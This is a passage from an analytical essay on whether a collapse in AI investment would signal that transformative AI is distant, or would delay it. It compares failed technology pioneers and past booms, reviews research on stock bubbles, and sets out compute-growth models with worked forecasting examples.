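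Griffith thinks such companies were too early because important complements were missing. Only 43 per cent of Americans used the internet in 2000, compared with 86 per cent in 2015. Over the same period, parcel networks improved and starting an online business became much cheaper. This explanation fits Pets.com, which had to ship heavy bags across the country, better than Webvan, which used its own vans.

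Tesco, a British supermarket chain, was already selling groceries online when the American online grocer Webvan failed. Its staff picked the orders from the shelves of existing shops, so it did not have to build warehouses before it had customers. By 2001 Tesco reported that the service was profitable, although a smaller share of people were online in Britain than in the United States. The technology for ordering groceries online was adequate by then, but Webvan had chosen an expensive way to fill the orders.

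Grocery delivery took much longer to become profitable in the United States. Instacart, founded in 2012, sends shoppers into ordinary supermarkets and takes orders mostly through a phone app. It made its first annual profit in 2022, after the pandemic led many people to try grocery delivery. By that test the American lag was 21 years, counting from 2001, but a forecaster who looked at Britain that year could have concluded that there was no lag.

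### Solyndra and solar panels

Solyndra, a Californian company, made solar panels out of glass tubes coated with a thin film of copper, indium, gallium and selenium. The tubes could catch light from every side, including light reflected from a white roof. Most importantly, they needed no polysilicon, the purified silicon used in ordinary panels. That looked like a large advantage in 2008, when a shortage had pushed the price of polysilicon above $400 a kilogram.

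Then producers, many of them in China, built a great deal of capacity. By the end of 2011 polysilicon cost around $30 a kilogram and ordinary panels had become much cheaper. Solyndra could not match their price and filed for bankruptcy in September 2011, two years after receiving a federal loan guarantee of $535 million. The Department of Energy's inspector general later concluded that the company had misled officials about its sales contracts. Many other solar makers failed in these years, including firms that made ordinary silicon panels.

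| End of year | Rough price of a silicon panel, per watt | Solar makers that went bankrupt that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $4 | |
| 2010 | just under $2 | |
| 2011 | just over $1 | Evergreen Solar, Solyndra |
| 2012 | 70 cents | Q-Cells, Abound Solar |
| 2013 | 70 cents | Suntech's main Chinese subsidiary |

Q-Cells was once the world's largest maker of solar cells, and Suntech the largest maker of panels. In 2012, a forecaster who judged solar power by the health of its leading firms would have been alarmed, even though panels cost about a sixth of what they had four years earlier.

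A falling price can exaggerate how much a technology has improved. Solar panel prices fell partly because factories were making more panels than customers wanted, and some firms were selling below cost to stay in business. If oversupply had been the only cause, prices should have risen back towards their old level once the weakest firms closed. Instead they levelled off in 2013 and then kept falling, to around 10 cents a watt by 2024. Most of the fall reflected real progress, because the surviving manufacturers had learned to make panels for much less.

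The lag for solar depends on whether subsidized sales count. It is zero if they do, because panels already worked and sold widely when Solyndra failed in 2011. Customers installed about 30 gigawatts that year, but much of the demand came from countries such as Germany and Italy that paid generous prices for solar electricity. In 2020 the International Energy Agency found that new solar plants were cheaper than new coal or gas plants in most countries. Measured to that point, the lag is nine years, still among the shortest of the six cases.

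### Argo AI, Cruise and robotaxis

Argo AI and Cruise both developed robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver. Two veterans of the self-driving programmes at Google and Uber founded Argo in 2016, and Ford and Volkswagen came to own most of it. In May 2022 Argo began running cars with nobody at the wheel in Miami and Austin. It closed that October because it could not attract new investors and its owners no longer wanted to fund it. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable self-driving cars at large scale were a long way off, and the company turned to systems that assist a human driver.

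Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016, got further. By 2023 it was charging for driverless rides in San Francisco. That October a human-driven car knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

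Much of that competition came from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020, two years before Argo closed. Waymo, the largest service, was giving 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024, less than two years after Farley said that profitable robotaxis at scale were a long way off. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million a week, *Fortune* reported that month.

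Farley may still turn out to be right about profit. Waymo has always relied on money from its parent company, Alphabet, and from outside investors, so robotaxis are not fully mature. They also still have technical limits. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and the company paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept operating on city streets. If the test of maturity is 100,000 paid rides a week, Argo failed two years before Waymo passed it, and Cruise failed four months after.

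### What separates the short lags from the long ones

| Firm | Failure | Main cause | Test of wide use, and year met | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric Vehicle Company | 1907 | Short-lived batteries, competition from petrol cars | A fifth of new cars are electric, 2024 | 117 years |
| Iridium | August 1999 | Spread of cellular networks | Satellites connect millions of phones, 2026 | 27 years |
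| Teledesic | October 2002 | Lost funding, costly launches | Starlink has 2.3 million customers, 2023 | 21 years |
| Lernout & Hauspie | November 2000 | Fraud, with weak sales behind it | Transcription as accurate as professionals', 2016 | 16 years |
| Webvan | July 2001 | Costly warehouses, too few orders | Instacart makes a yearly profit, 2022 | 21 years |
| Solyndra | September 2011 | Cheaper panels from rivals | Already selling widely, 2011 | 0 |
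| Argo AI | October 2022 | Owners stopped funding it | Waymo gives 100,000 paid rides a week, 2024 | 2 years |
| Cruise | December 2024 | Accident, lost permits, owner stopped funding it | Same test, already met | 0 |

The median of these eight lags is between 16 and 21 years. A forecaster should not use that as an average wait, because a different choice of firms would give a different figure and the lags differ for reasons that people could partly see at the time.

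The most useful clue to how long a technology will take to mature after a pioneer fails is where the pioneer's customers went. Solyndra's customers bought other solar panels, and people who wanted a robotaxi could ride with Waymo. In both industries, other firms were doing well with the same technology, and the lag was short. The Electric Vehicle Company lost its passengers to petrol cabs and Iridium lost its callers to cellular phones, because a different technology served the same need better. The electric car and the satellite phone could not mature until something else changed. Webvan fits this pattern only if the forecaster looks abroad, where Tesco was succeeding with a cheaper version of the same service.

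The technology that pioneers lacked was usually one they did not make themselves. The Electric Vehicle Company depended on battery makers, and Teledesic depended on rocket builders. In 2002, news about Teledesic was a poor guide to when satellite internet would arrive. Launch prices were a better guide, and they kept falling after Teledesic gave up. An even better guide would have been an estimate of how low launch prices had to fall before a network of hundreds of satellites could pay for itself.

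Contemporaries often got the cause wrong, though, and a forecaster has to judge a failure before historians have worked out why it happened. Teledesic blamed the financial markets, where it could not raise money, but the markets recovered years before anyone built a successful satellite internet service. Farley treated Argo's troubles as evidence about the whole field when Waymo was already operating. Nearly a century after the Electric Vehicle Company collapsed, Kirsch and Mom were still arguing with Rae about whether the battery or the business model had caused the collapse.

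None of these lags measures how much a failure delayed its technology. For satellite internet, we would need to know when it would have arrived if Teledesic had raised the money it needed. More funding for electric cabs probably wouldn't have brought electric cars much sooner, since it could not have produced a lithium-ion battery in 1907. The effect of funding is harder to judge for satellites. A network funded in 2002 might have given rocket makers a large customer and brought cheap launches sooner, or it might have gone bankrupt as Iridium did.

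Judging a technology by a healthy rival can also be misleading. In March 2000, shares in the speech recognition company Lernout & Hauspie were at a record high, and it was about to take over its strongest American competitor.

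## Booms that did not deliver, and what a collapse would show

The previous section covered only technologies that recovered or nearly did. People who think a collapse of the leading AI companies would show that transformative AI is further off point to the booms that failed. They also have an argument that does not depend on history.

The simplest version of the argument circulated in online discussions of AI safety in late 2025. It concerns large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. If these models led quickly to AI that can do almost any work a person can do, the companies selling them would earn so much that their current valuations would look low, and there would be no bubble. So if there is a bubble, these models will not lead quickly to such AI.

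The reasoning is valid, so anyone who accepts the first claim and sees a bubble has to accept the conclusion. The argument also works without certainty, as long as a collapse is much more likely if transformative AI is distant than if it is close.

There are good reasons to think a collapse would be evidence that general AI is far off. Investors expect AI to make workers much more productive, and the largest of them can see accounts and plans that outsiders cannot. Supporters of the argument add that financial analysts are not counting on general AI. Analysts mostly value AI as an extension of ordinary software, useful for writing code and answering customers, so a collapse would mean that AI had missed a fairly modest target. One supporter compared this with chess. A computer that cannot play chess competently is clearly a long way from general intelligence, but one that plays very well,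 as IBM's Deep Blue did in the 1990s, may be just as far away.

Models improved rapidly in 2026 and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Supporters also thought in 2025 that models were improving only slowly outside programming and that adding compute was bringing smaller gains, but those points are now out of date. If a collapse came now, a forecaster would have to decide how much it showed beyond what anyone can already see the models do.

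### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The best historical support comes from AI itself. Expert systems were programs that worked on problems such as diagnosing blood infections by applying rules their builders had drawn from interviews with specialists. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes the most famous one, XCON, which worked out how to configure computers ordered from the manufacturer DEC. It began with 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Senator (2026) reports in *Implications for AI Research* that estimates of investment in expert systems are typically around $1 billion for 1985 alone.

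Governments joined in. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had pioneered expert systems and co-founded three companies, warned that Japan would overtake the United States unless Washington spent heavily too. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme and promised it would produce self-driving military vehicles.

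The next year Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, described a worst case to a conference of AI researchers. The vehicles would fail to roll, the Japanese government would give up, every start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the term AI. He called this unlikely, but much of it happened. DARPA abandoned its vehicle at the end of 1987. Japan's project ended in 1992 without producing the conversational computers. Symbolics, which made expensive workstations for AI programs, filed for bankruptcy in 1993. By 2010 English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak.

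The main trouble with expert systems was that they were meant to replace experts but needed new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. Even at $200,000 each, they would have cost less than a third of the savings DEC reported, so XCON probably paid for itself. Few other companies could do the same, because AI specialists were scarce and expensive. The programs also could not learn, and Senator recalls that they became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. Relational databases came out of university and company laboratories at about the same time, and similar start-ups sold them. Those start-ups thrived, and one became Oracle.

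A forecaster who concluded in 1990 that computers would not match human experts for decades would have been right. The Fifth Generation's goal arrived about thirty years late, through neural networks, which learn from data and need no handwritten rules. AI textbooks of the 1980s mostly left them out, but they made a breakthrough in recognising images in 2012, and by the 2020s people could hold long conversations with a computer.

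The bust is weaker evidence at the level of particular companies. General-purpose workstations overtook Symbolics's machines at far lower prices. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* points out that the cheap computers that supplanted expert systems later gave neural networks the computing power they needed. Symbolics therefore failed partly because of the same rapid improvement in ordinary computers that brought the success of neural networks closer. The expert-system companies also took so long to disappear that anyone waiting for them to fail before doubting expert systems would have waited at least a decade too long. Logica bought Carnegie Group in 1998, another firm bought Inference in 1999, and IntelliCorp did not sell its assets until 2019.

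### Nuclear power

Nuclear power worked but never reached the scale people expected. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that both promoted and regulated the industry, forecast about a thousand reactors in the United States by 2000. That year, 104 reactors were running, and they supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity.

Orders peaked at about forty reactors in 1973 and had fallen to two by 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7 per cent a year but grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities needed fewer power stations of any kind. Reactors were also taking longer to build, and many cost several times the original estimates. Utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactors and ordered no more for about thirty years after 1978.

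Four companies had built almost all American reactors, and none went bankrupt when orders stopped. General Electric turned to selling fuel and maintenance for existing reactors, and remained one of the world's most valuable companies. Westinghouse came closer to failing, because it had promised utilities uranium at fixed prices and could not honour the contracts when the price rose sharply in the 1970s. Its worst crisis, in the early 1990s, came mainly from bad property loans. The engineering group ABB bought Combustion Engineering in 1990. Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor at Three Mile Island, filed for bankruptcy in 2000 because of asbestos claims.

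The companies that bought reactors suffered more than the ones that sold them. A group of public utilities in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983, and the main utility in New Hampshire went bankrupt in 1988 over the cost of its Seabrook plant. Westinghouse's nuclear business survived thirty years without orders, then went bankrupt in 2017, under a new owner, while it was building the first new American reactors in a generation.

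Nuclear power ran behind schedule for decades while the companies that built the reactors survived. General Electric and Westinghouse also sold turbines, appliances and much else, so their accounts were a poor guide to how reactors were doing. *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch's study of 58 major innovations, uses the term "pure play" for a firm whose fortunes depend closely on one technology. OpenAI and Anthropic are close to pure plays, while Google and Microsoft are more like General Electric. If AI disappointed, Google could carry on for years with the profits from its other businesses, so a forecaster could learn very little from its good health.

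### Fuel cells

Even the survival of a company devoted to a single technology can mislead us about when that technology will arrive. A fuel cell makes electricity from hydrogen and gives off water, and in the late 1990s many people expected it to replace the petrol engine. In 1997 Daimler-Benz, working with the Canadian fuel-cell maker Ballard, talked of producing 100,000 fuel-cell cars a year by 2005. Plug Power, an American fuel-cell maker, went public in 1999 at $15 a share. The shares reached about $150 by March 2000, then fell by more than nine-tenths by the end of 2001.

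Fuel-cell cars did not arrive in 2005. The cells were expensive and drivers had almost nowhere to buy hydrogen. Toyota began selling a fuel-cell car in 2014, but in 2024 there were only about 100,000 fuel-cell vehicles worldwide, roughly the number Daimler had once hoped to make each year. Cars without exhaust fumes did arrive, but they ran on batteries. Fuel cells found smaller markets in forklifts and, more recently, in powering data centres.

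Ballard and Plug Power both outlived the boom, having raised a lot of money while their share prices were high. Ballard passed its car business to Daimler and Ford in 2008. Plug Power was still trading 25 years after the crash, though it had never made an annual profit. Patient shareholders can keep a company going for a long time while its main market fails to appear.

| Boom | What people expected | Whether it came | What happened to the companies |
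|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems, 1980s | Programs that do specialists' work | By another method, decades later | Symbolics went bankrupt in 1993, others were sold later |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | Computers that reason and converse | By another method, about 30 years late | A government project, so no single firm depended on it |
| US nuclear power, 1960s and 1970s | About 1,000 reactors by 2000 | Never, though the reactors worked | None of the four builders went bankrupt when orders stopped |
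| Fuel-cell cars, around 2000 | Mass production by about 2005 | By another method, batteries | Ballard and Plug Power survived |

These booms are in the table because they disappointed, so they cannot show how often booms disappoint. Three of the four promises came true by a different method, which suggests that a bust is better evidence against a method than against the goal. A bust is therefore a weaker reason to doubt that a technology will arrive by 2050 than by 2035, because finding and developing a new method takes time.

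### How often important inventions have bubbles

To use a bubble as evidence, we need to know how often successful technologies have one. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) studied 51 major innovations that companies introduced between 1825 and 2000. It used a statistical test to check whether, after each product went on sale, the share prices of the firms behind it rose rapidly and later fell. It found bubbles in 37 of the 51 cases (73 per cent).

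The bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, when it was more visible to the public, and when it could create markets for other products, as the smartphone did for apps. All three describe AI well. The firms usually raised new money from shareholders during the bubble, and raised more when it was bigger. According to INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), a summary from the journal's publisher, this money was associated with a faster and stronger rise in awareness of the innovation, even after the bubble burst.

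Investors who bought the firms' shares when the bubble began and held them until it ended did better than the market as a whole. The people who lost money had bought near the top. As a group, investors were right that the innovation was valuable but overestimated its value.

These figures limit what we can infer from a bubble, as Golder and Tellis's figures did for failed pioneers. If 73 per cent of major innovations have a bubble, then a bubble is at most 1/0.73, or about 1.4, times as likely for an innovation that will come to little as for a major one. Someone who put the chance of an innovation coming to little at 20 per cent could raise it to at most about 26 per cent after seeing a bubble. With only 51 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 59 to 83 per cent, but even 59 per cent would raise the limit only to 1.7.

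The limit applies to bubbles as Sorescu and colleagues define them. A fall in share prices is much milder than a collapse in which the leading companies cannot raise any money. Far fewer than 73 per cent of successful innovations probably went through such a collapse, so its limit would be higher. The 51 innovations were also already on sale, unlike transformative AI.

Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 technologies from 1850 to 1970 and deliberately looked for innovations without bubbles as well as those with them. They counted a boom and bust as a bubble only if it drew in inexperienced investors. They found no speculation around insulin, although it saved the lives of children with diabetes, while radio had a spectacular boom and bust. A technology can therefore matter enormously without attracting speculation.

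Their most useful comparison is of one electric street lighting system in two cities. In 1879 Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with arc lamps. His company's investors were wealthy local businessmen who intended to keep their shares, and no bubble formed there. In 1882 a company selling the same lamps in Britain became part of a wild boom in electrical shares, which fell sharply that May. The London Stock Exchange charged low commissions, accepted small companies and gave buyers up to two weeks to pay, so people could gamble on shares they could not afford. The lamps were equally good in both places, but whether a bubble formed depended on who could buy the shares.

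The bust still did some harm. Goldfarb and Kirsch say that Parliament, encouraged by the gas companies, then passed a law that held back electric lighting, and London stayed dark well into the 1890s while Paris and New York were lit.

### Losing money on a technology that works

Investors can lose money on a technology that transforms the economy, as they did with radio, although the argument from a bubble assumes that such a technology must reward the people who pay for it. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that a share in RCA, the leading American radio company, cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Even counting dividends, the price did not get back to its 1929 level until the 1960s. Yet the share of American homes with a radio roughly doubled, from about 40 per cent in 1930 to more than 80 per cent in 1940. Investors in 1929 had paid far too much for RCA's shares,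 and the crash was not a sign that radio would spread slowly.

Railways are a similar case over a longer period. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn't equate with bubbles* cites research for the bank UBS, which found that American railway shares had beaten the overall market since 1900. Despite the dot-com crash of 2000, technology shares returned 14.1 per cent a year over the 29 years to the end of 2025, against 10 per cent for the American market.

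Competition can also make investors lose money on a technology that succeeds. Suppose some software saves its customers $100 billion a year. A single seller might charge them $60 billion. Five sellers with near-identical products would undercut each other until the price was close to the cost of running the software, perhaps $10 billion, and customers would keep the other $90 billion. Investors who had valued the sellers expecting $60 billion a year would lose heavily, although the software was just as useful. AI companies face this risk because free, downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, which limits what the leaders can charge.

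Investors seem to be bad at allowing for this. Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, used more than a million patents to compare share-price reactions to innovations with the companies' later results. During bubbles, an innovation raised its creator's share price by 40 per cent more than later results justified. Competitors' share prices barely moved, although their profits suffered. Investors were valuing each innovator as if nobody else would innovate. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth*, argues that stock-market manias can do some good. Society gains several times as much from company research as the companies do, so sensible investors would fund too little of it, and a mania can make up some of the shortfall.

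A share price can fall because a technology is succeeding. Pastor and Veronesi (2005), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, modelled how this can happen with rational investors. At first a new technology is used on a small scale and nobody knows how productive it will be. If it fails, only a few people lose, and investors can protect themselves by holding other shares. As it becomes likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, everyone's income comes to depend on it, and holding other shares no longer helps. Investors then demand a higher return for the risk, so they pay less for the shares. In hindsight the rise and fall looks like a bubble. Pastor and Veronesi found patterns that fit the model in American railways before the Civil War and in the internet around 2000.

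The claim that a technology close to transforming the economy cannot be in a bubble is therefore too strong. Whether a collapse would still be evidence that the technology is not close depends on who loses money. If AI companies were undercutting each other while customers used more and more AI, chip makers and data centre owners should still do well, because they supply the computing. Competition between AI companies could not easily explain a collapse that included the chip makers and came with falling use. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) makes a similar distinction between a bust of "dashed expectations", when the technology itself brings less than people hoped, and a "profitability bust", when it delivers but companies cannot keep enough of the gains. The expert-systems bust was the first kind, because customers gave up the programs.

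A company that borrows for three years to build something that needs six can also go bankrupt, even if the project would have succeeded with more time. If investors gave up on AI in 2027, that would show that they did not expect enough profit soon. It would be fairly good evidence about AI in 2029, but much weaker evidence about 2035 or 2050.

### A model of boom and bust

All these cases involve particular mistakes by particular people. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, ask whether booms and busts could arise without any mistake, from the way that investment responds to demand. They describe the market for one technology with three equations:

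change in supply = b × investment − d × supply

change in demand = r × demand × (1 − demand ÷ capacity) − α × supply × demand

change in investment = α × supply × demand − c × investment

Investment builds supply, which wears out at rate d. Demand grows towards the market's capacity and shrinks as supply satisfies it. Investment rises when supply meets plenty of demand and otherwise declines at rate c. Ecologists use similar equations for foxes and rabbits, where supply corresponds to the foxes and demand to the rabbits.

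The outcome depends on α, which sets how strongly sales attract new investment. With the values that Roman and Bertolotti chose for the other quantities, the market never gets going if α is below 0.001, because investment fades before it can build up supply. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market overshoots a little and then settles. Above 0.005, it keeps cycling between boom and bust, even without an outside shock. High demand attracts a rush of investment, the new supply uses up the demand, investment dries up, supply decays and demand recovers.

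Roman and Bertolotti then connect ten technologies in a network, each linked to five others, so that growing demand for one raises the capacity of its neighbours. In this version the busts start at lower levels of investment and become irregular. Two runs that began almost identically soon diverged, so nobody in such a market could predict crashes far ahead. The result resembles the trade in NFTs, digital collectables whose market boomed and crashed around 2021. They conclude that a new AI winter is plausible but not inevitable.

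They chose the numbers to illustrate what the equations can do, and say that the model is "not predictive in a temporal sense". They also chose a type of equation known for producing cycles, so the cycles are no surprise. Their advice to spread knowledge more freely between technologies is also a little awkward, because in the full model a higher rate of spread is one of the two things that set off the busts. They reply in part that open standards would keep a few dominant technologies from amplifying each boom.

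The model gives little support to the idea that a crash would show transformative AI to be distant, though it is usually read as a warning about AI. None of its quantities measures how good a technology is or how close it is to some goal, and the market's capacity keeps growing even through the busts. In the model, a crash shows that investment had been responding strongly to demand or that the technologies were closely linked, both of which we already know about AI.

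### Updating on booms as well as crashes

If bad news counts as evidence, good news must too, and this applies to whole booms as well as to single funding rounds. Investors raised OpenAI's valuation above a trillion dollars in the years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Anyone who would treat their withdrawal as evidence about when the technology will arrive should also count that rise. For someone who did move their predicted date earlier as valuations rose, a crash might do little more than return them to their original estimate.

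Supporters of the argument can correctly reply that the two movements need not be the same size, as in the chess comparison. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2035. The forecaster also thinks a general collapse of AI funding in the next two years has a 10 per cent chance if transformative AI will arrive by 2035, and a 30 per cent chance if it will not. A collapse would cut the forecaster's estimate from 40 per cent to 18 per cent, and two years without one would raise it to 46 per cent.

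A collapse would move the forecast by 22 points, while the absence of one would move it by only 6 in the opposite direction, because a collapse is less likely. Weighted by their probabilities, the two movements must cancel out. Otherwise the forecaster could predict which way the forecast would move, and should already have moved it.

When a predicted crash doesn't happen, people easily forget to become slightly more confident that the technology will arrive, because no event prompts them to. Those who warned in autumn 2025 of a crash, and thought it would be strong evidence against transformative AI, should have been slightly more confident by late 2026 that transformative AI was coming. AI shares had fallen by then, but Anthropic's public offering showed that funding for the field had not collapsed.

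## The view that lost funding delays the technology

A crash could slow AI down even if it revealed nothing about how good the technology is. AI models have improved largely because companies have used more compute to train them and to run the experiments that lead to better training methods. Investors provide much of the money for that compute. If they stopped, companies would install fewer chips, run fewer experiments and train smaller models than they had planned.

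Some technologies depend much less on investors. A reader of Benjamin Todd's newsletter gave the example of the iPhone. Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way of investing it, so a bursting bubble would not have hurt the iPhone much. The reader argued that progress in AI, by contrast, comes from exponential growth in compute and algorithms, which depends on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field.

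In May 2024, Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thought a 50 per cent fall in AI shares might push his forecast for transformative AI back by a couple of years. That figure combines the delay a crash might cause with the evidence it might give about AI's prospects. Todd expected a crash to reduce investment, for instance because start-ups without revenue would struggle to raise money, but he also thought it might show that investors expected less of AI in the near term.

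A fall in share prices does not delay a technology unless companies also spend less. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, fell by about 60 per cent in 2022, but AI companies kept buying more chips every year.

### Compute that companies have already ordered

Todd made a similar point in his reply to the reader. He agreed that a large and lasting fall in spending on compute would slow AI a lot, but thought shares could crash without spending falling by nearly as much. The largest buyers of compute are companies such as Microsoft and Google, whose other revenue holds up fairly well in a recession. Todd admitted that this argument had become less plausible since he first wrote, because the big technology companies had begun spending much more on data centres relative to their revenue and funding more of that spending with debt.

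Todd also argued that past investment had already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute. If companies cut their spending now, the effects might not appear for a couple of years, and by then further advances might have attracted new money. The reader had worried that lower investment would lead to worse models, and then to still lower investment, but thought this spiral less likely after considering Todd's argument.

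Suppose a funding crash stops companies from ordering data centres during 2028, and each data centre takes two years to build. Those ordered in 2026 and 2027 still open in 2028 and 2029, so compute keeps growing on schedule until 2030. No new data centres open that year, and the next ones open in 2031. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2029 could therefore almost ignore the crash, but it would matter to someone who expects it in 2032. In practice some companies would abandon half-built sites, so part of the effect would come sooner.

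The delay between ordering compute and using it is getting longer. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long companies have to wait at different levels of investment:

| Investment in compute | What the company has to do | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 0.5 |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 |
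| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 |
| $300 billion | Build a new, cutting-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. It expects this to slow investment even without a crash, because nobody knows what the next model will earn. Investors would rather pay for one tenfold increase at a time and see what each model earns before paying for the next. The longer each round takes, the less often they can decide to spend more. In 2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate somebody would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with the longer waits Epoch AI expects, the date moves to about 2035.

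These waits can shrink. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is more typical, and Epoch AI accepts that each tenfold increase might add only four months. But if Epoch AI is roughly right, long waits protect progress at first after a crash, because projects under way keep delivering, and then slow the recovery, because returning money takes years to become working chips.

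### From compute to time horizons

To estimate how long a loss of compute would delay AI, a forecaster needs to know how much AI improves as compute grows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a simple model of this relationship. It measures progress by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An AI model with a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew exponentially.

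The model has four quantities. Y is the time horizon, C is the compute a company uses for training, and E is the compute it uses for experiments. A measures how good its algorithms are, so that if a new method gets the same result from half the compute, A doubles. The first assumption is that time horizon depends only on algorithms multiplied by training compute:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be almost any smooth function. The second assumption is that experiments improve the algorithms:

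yearly change in A = k × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here k is a constant, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the algorithms improve.

The argument then works with growth rates. Suppose that 1 per cent more training compute lengthens the time horizon by ε per cent. Better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so:

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

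To find how fast the algorithms improve, divide the second assumption by A:

growth of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

If experimental compute grows steadily, the top of this fraction grows at λ times the growth rate of E, and the bottom grows at β times the growth rate of A. When the algorithms improve too slowly to keep up, the fraction rises and their progress speeds up; the reverse happens when they improve too fast. The growth rate of A therefore settles at λ ÷ β times that of E, where the top and bottom grow equally fast. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, with compute growing as fast as it has been, growth settles within months.

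Finally, they assume that companies keep splitting their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, so that both grow at the same rate. That gives their main result:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so within the model ε must have been constant. If it stays constant, time horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues put ε at about 0.45 and use an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. With these values, ten doublings of compute produce almost nine doublings of time horizon. Nearly half of this growth comes through research, so a company that protected its training runs and cut only its experiments would still slow down considerably.

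Suppose compute has been growing fourfold a year, which is two doublings, and after a crash it only doubles each year. Its growth rate has halved, so the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Starting from one hour, the time horizon would have reached about 116 hours, or nearly three weeks of full-time work, after four years at the old pace. At the new pace, it reaches about 11 hours in four years and takes another four to reach 116, because halving the growth rate doubles the wait for any milestone.

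The basic model leaves out researchers, who also matter. Whitfill and colleagues tried a version in which algorithmic progress depends on both staff and experimental compute. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while the growth of compute halved, the growth of time horizons would fall by about 45 per cent instead of 50. A crash would probably stop much of the hiring too, which would bring the figure back towards 50.

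### Projections from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. In that forecast, compute grows at about the historical rate until around 2028 and then slows. They assumed that growth would stay at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that chips would keep getting cheaper as they had since 2018.

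In this projection, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. The delay is about two years for one-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability and seven years for one-month tasks at 80 per cent. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI reaches the easier ones while compute is still growing quickly, whereas most of the progress towards the harder ones comes after that growth slows.

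These delays come from comparing OpenAI's spending plan with a trend in which compute keeps multiplying forever, which no company could pay for. They do not measure the effect of a crash, and a forecaster who expects spending to level off has already counted them. A crash would add a further delay because companies would buy less compute than they had planned, and that delay may be much shorter than seven years.

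### Testing the model

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model, the claim that ε is constant. They used two families of AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share the same algorithms, so only compute varies. The researchers estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks and measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR normally does.

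If ε is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for every family. One shared slope explained 90.6 per cent of the variation within families, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line levelled off for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained all the Llama models on the same amount of text and so did not use the extra compute efficiently. After a correction for this, the shared slope explained 94.9 per cent.

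Some levelling off remained. A curve that bends slightly downwards fitted better still, explaining 97.2 per cent, and using it raises the forecast delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven. Whitfill and colleagues call their evidence broadly consistent with the theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two families.

Those fits don't test the other half of the model, in which experimental compute drives better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026) give some reason to doubt that half in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined the publicly known training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year, and trained small models on every combination. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If that holds for the largest models, much of what looks like algorithmic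 progress comes from collecting and filtering text, which may depend more on people than on chips. But their largest runs used roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute that trained DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of 2024. A company short of money would also cut its data budget, so even if their result holds, a crash would still do most of the harm, with more of it coming through cuts to data work.

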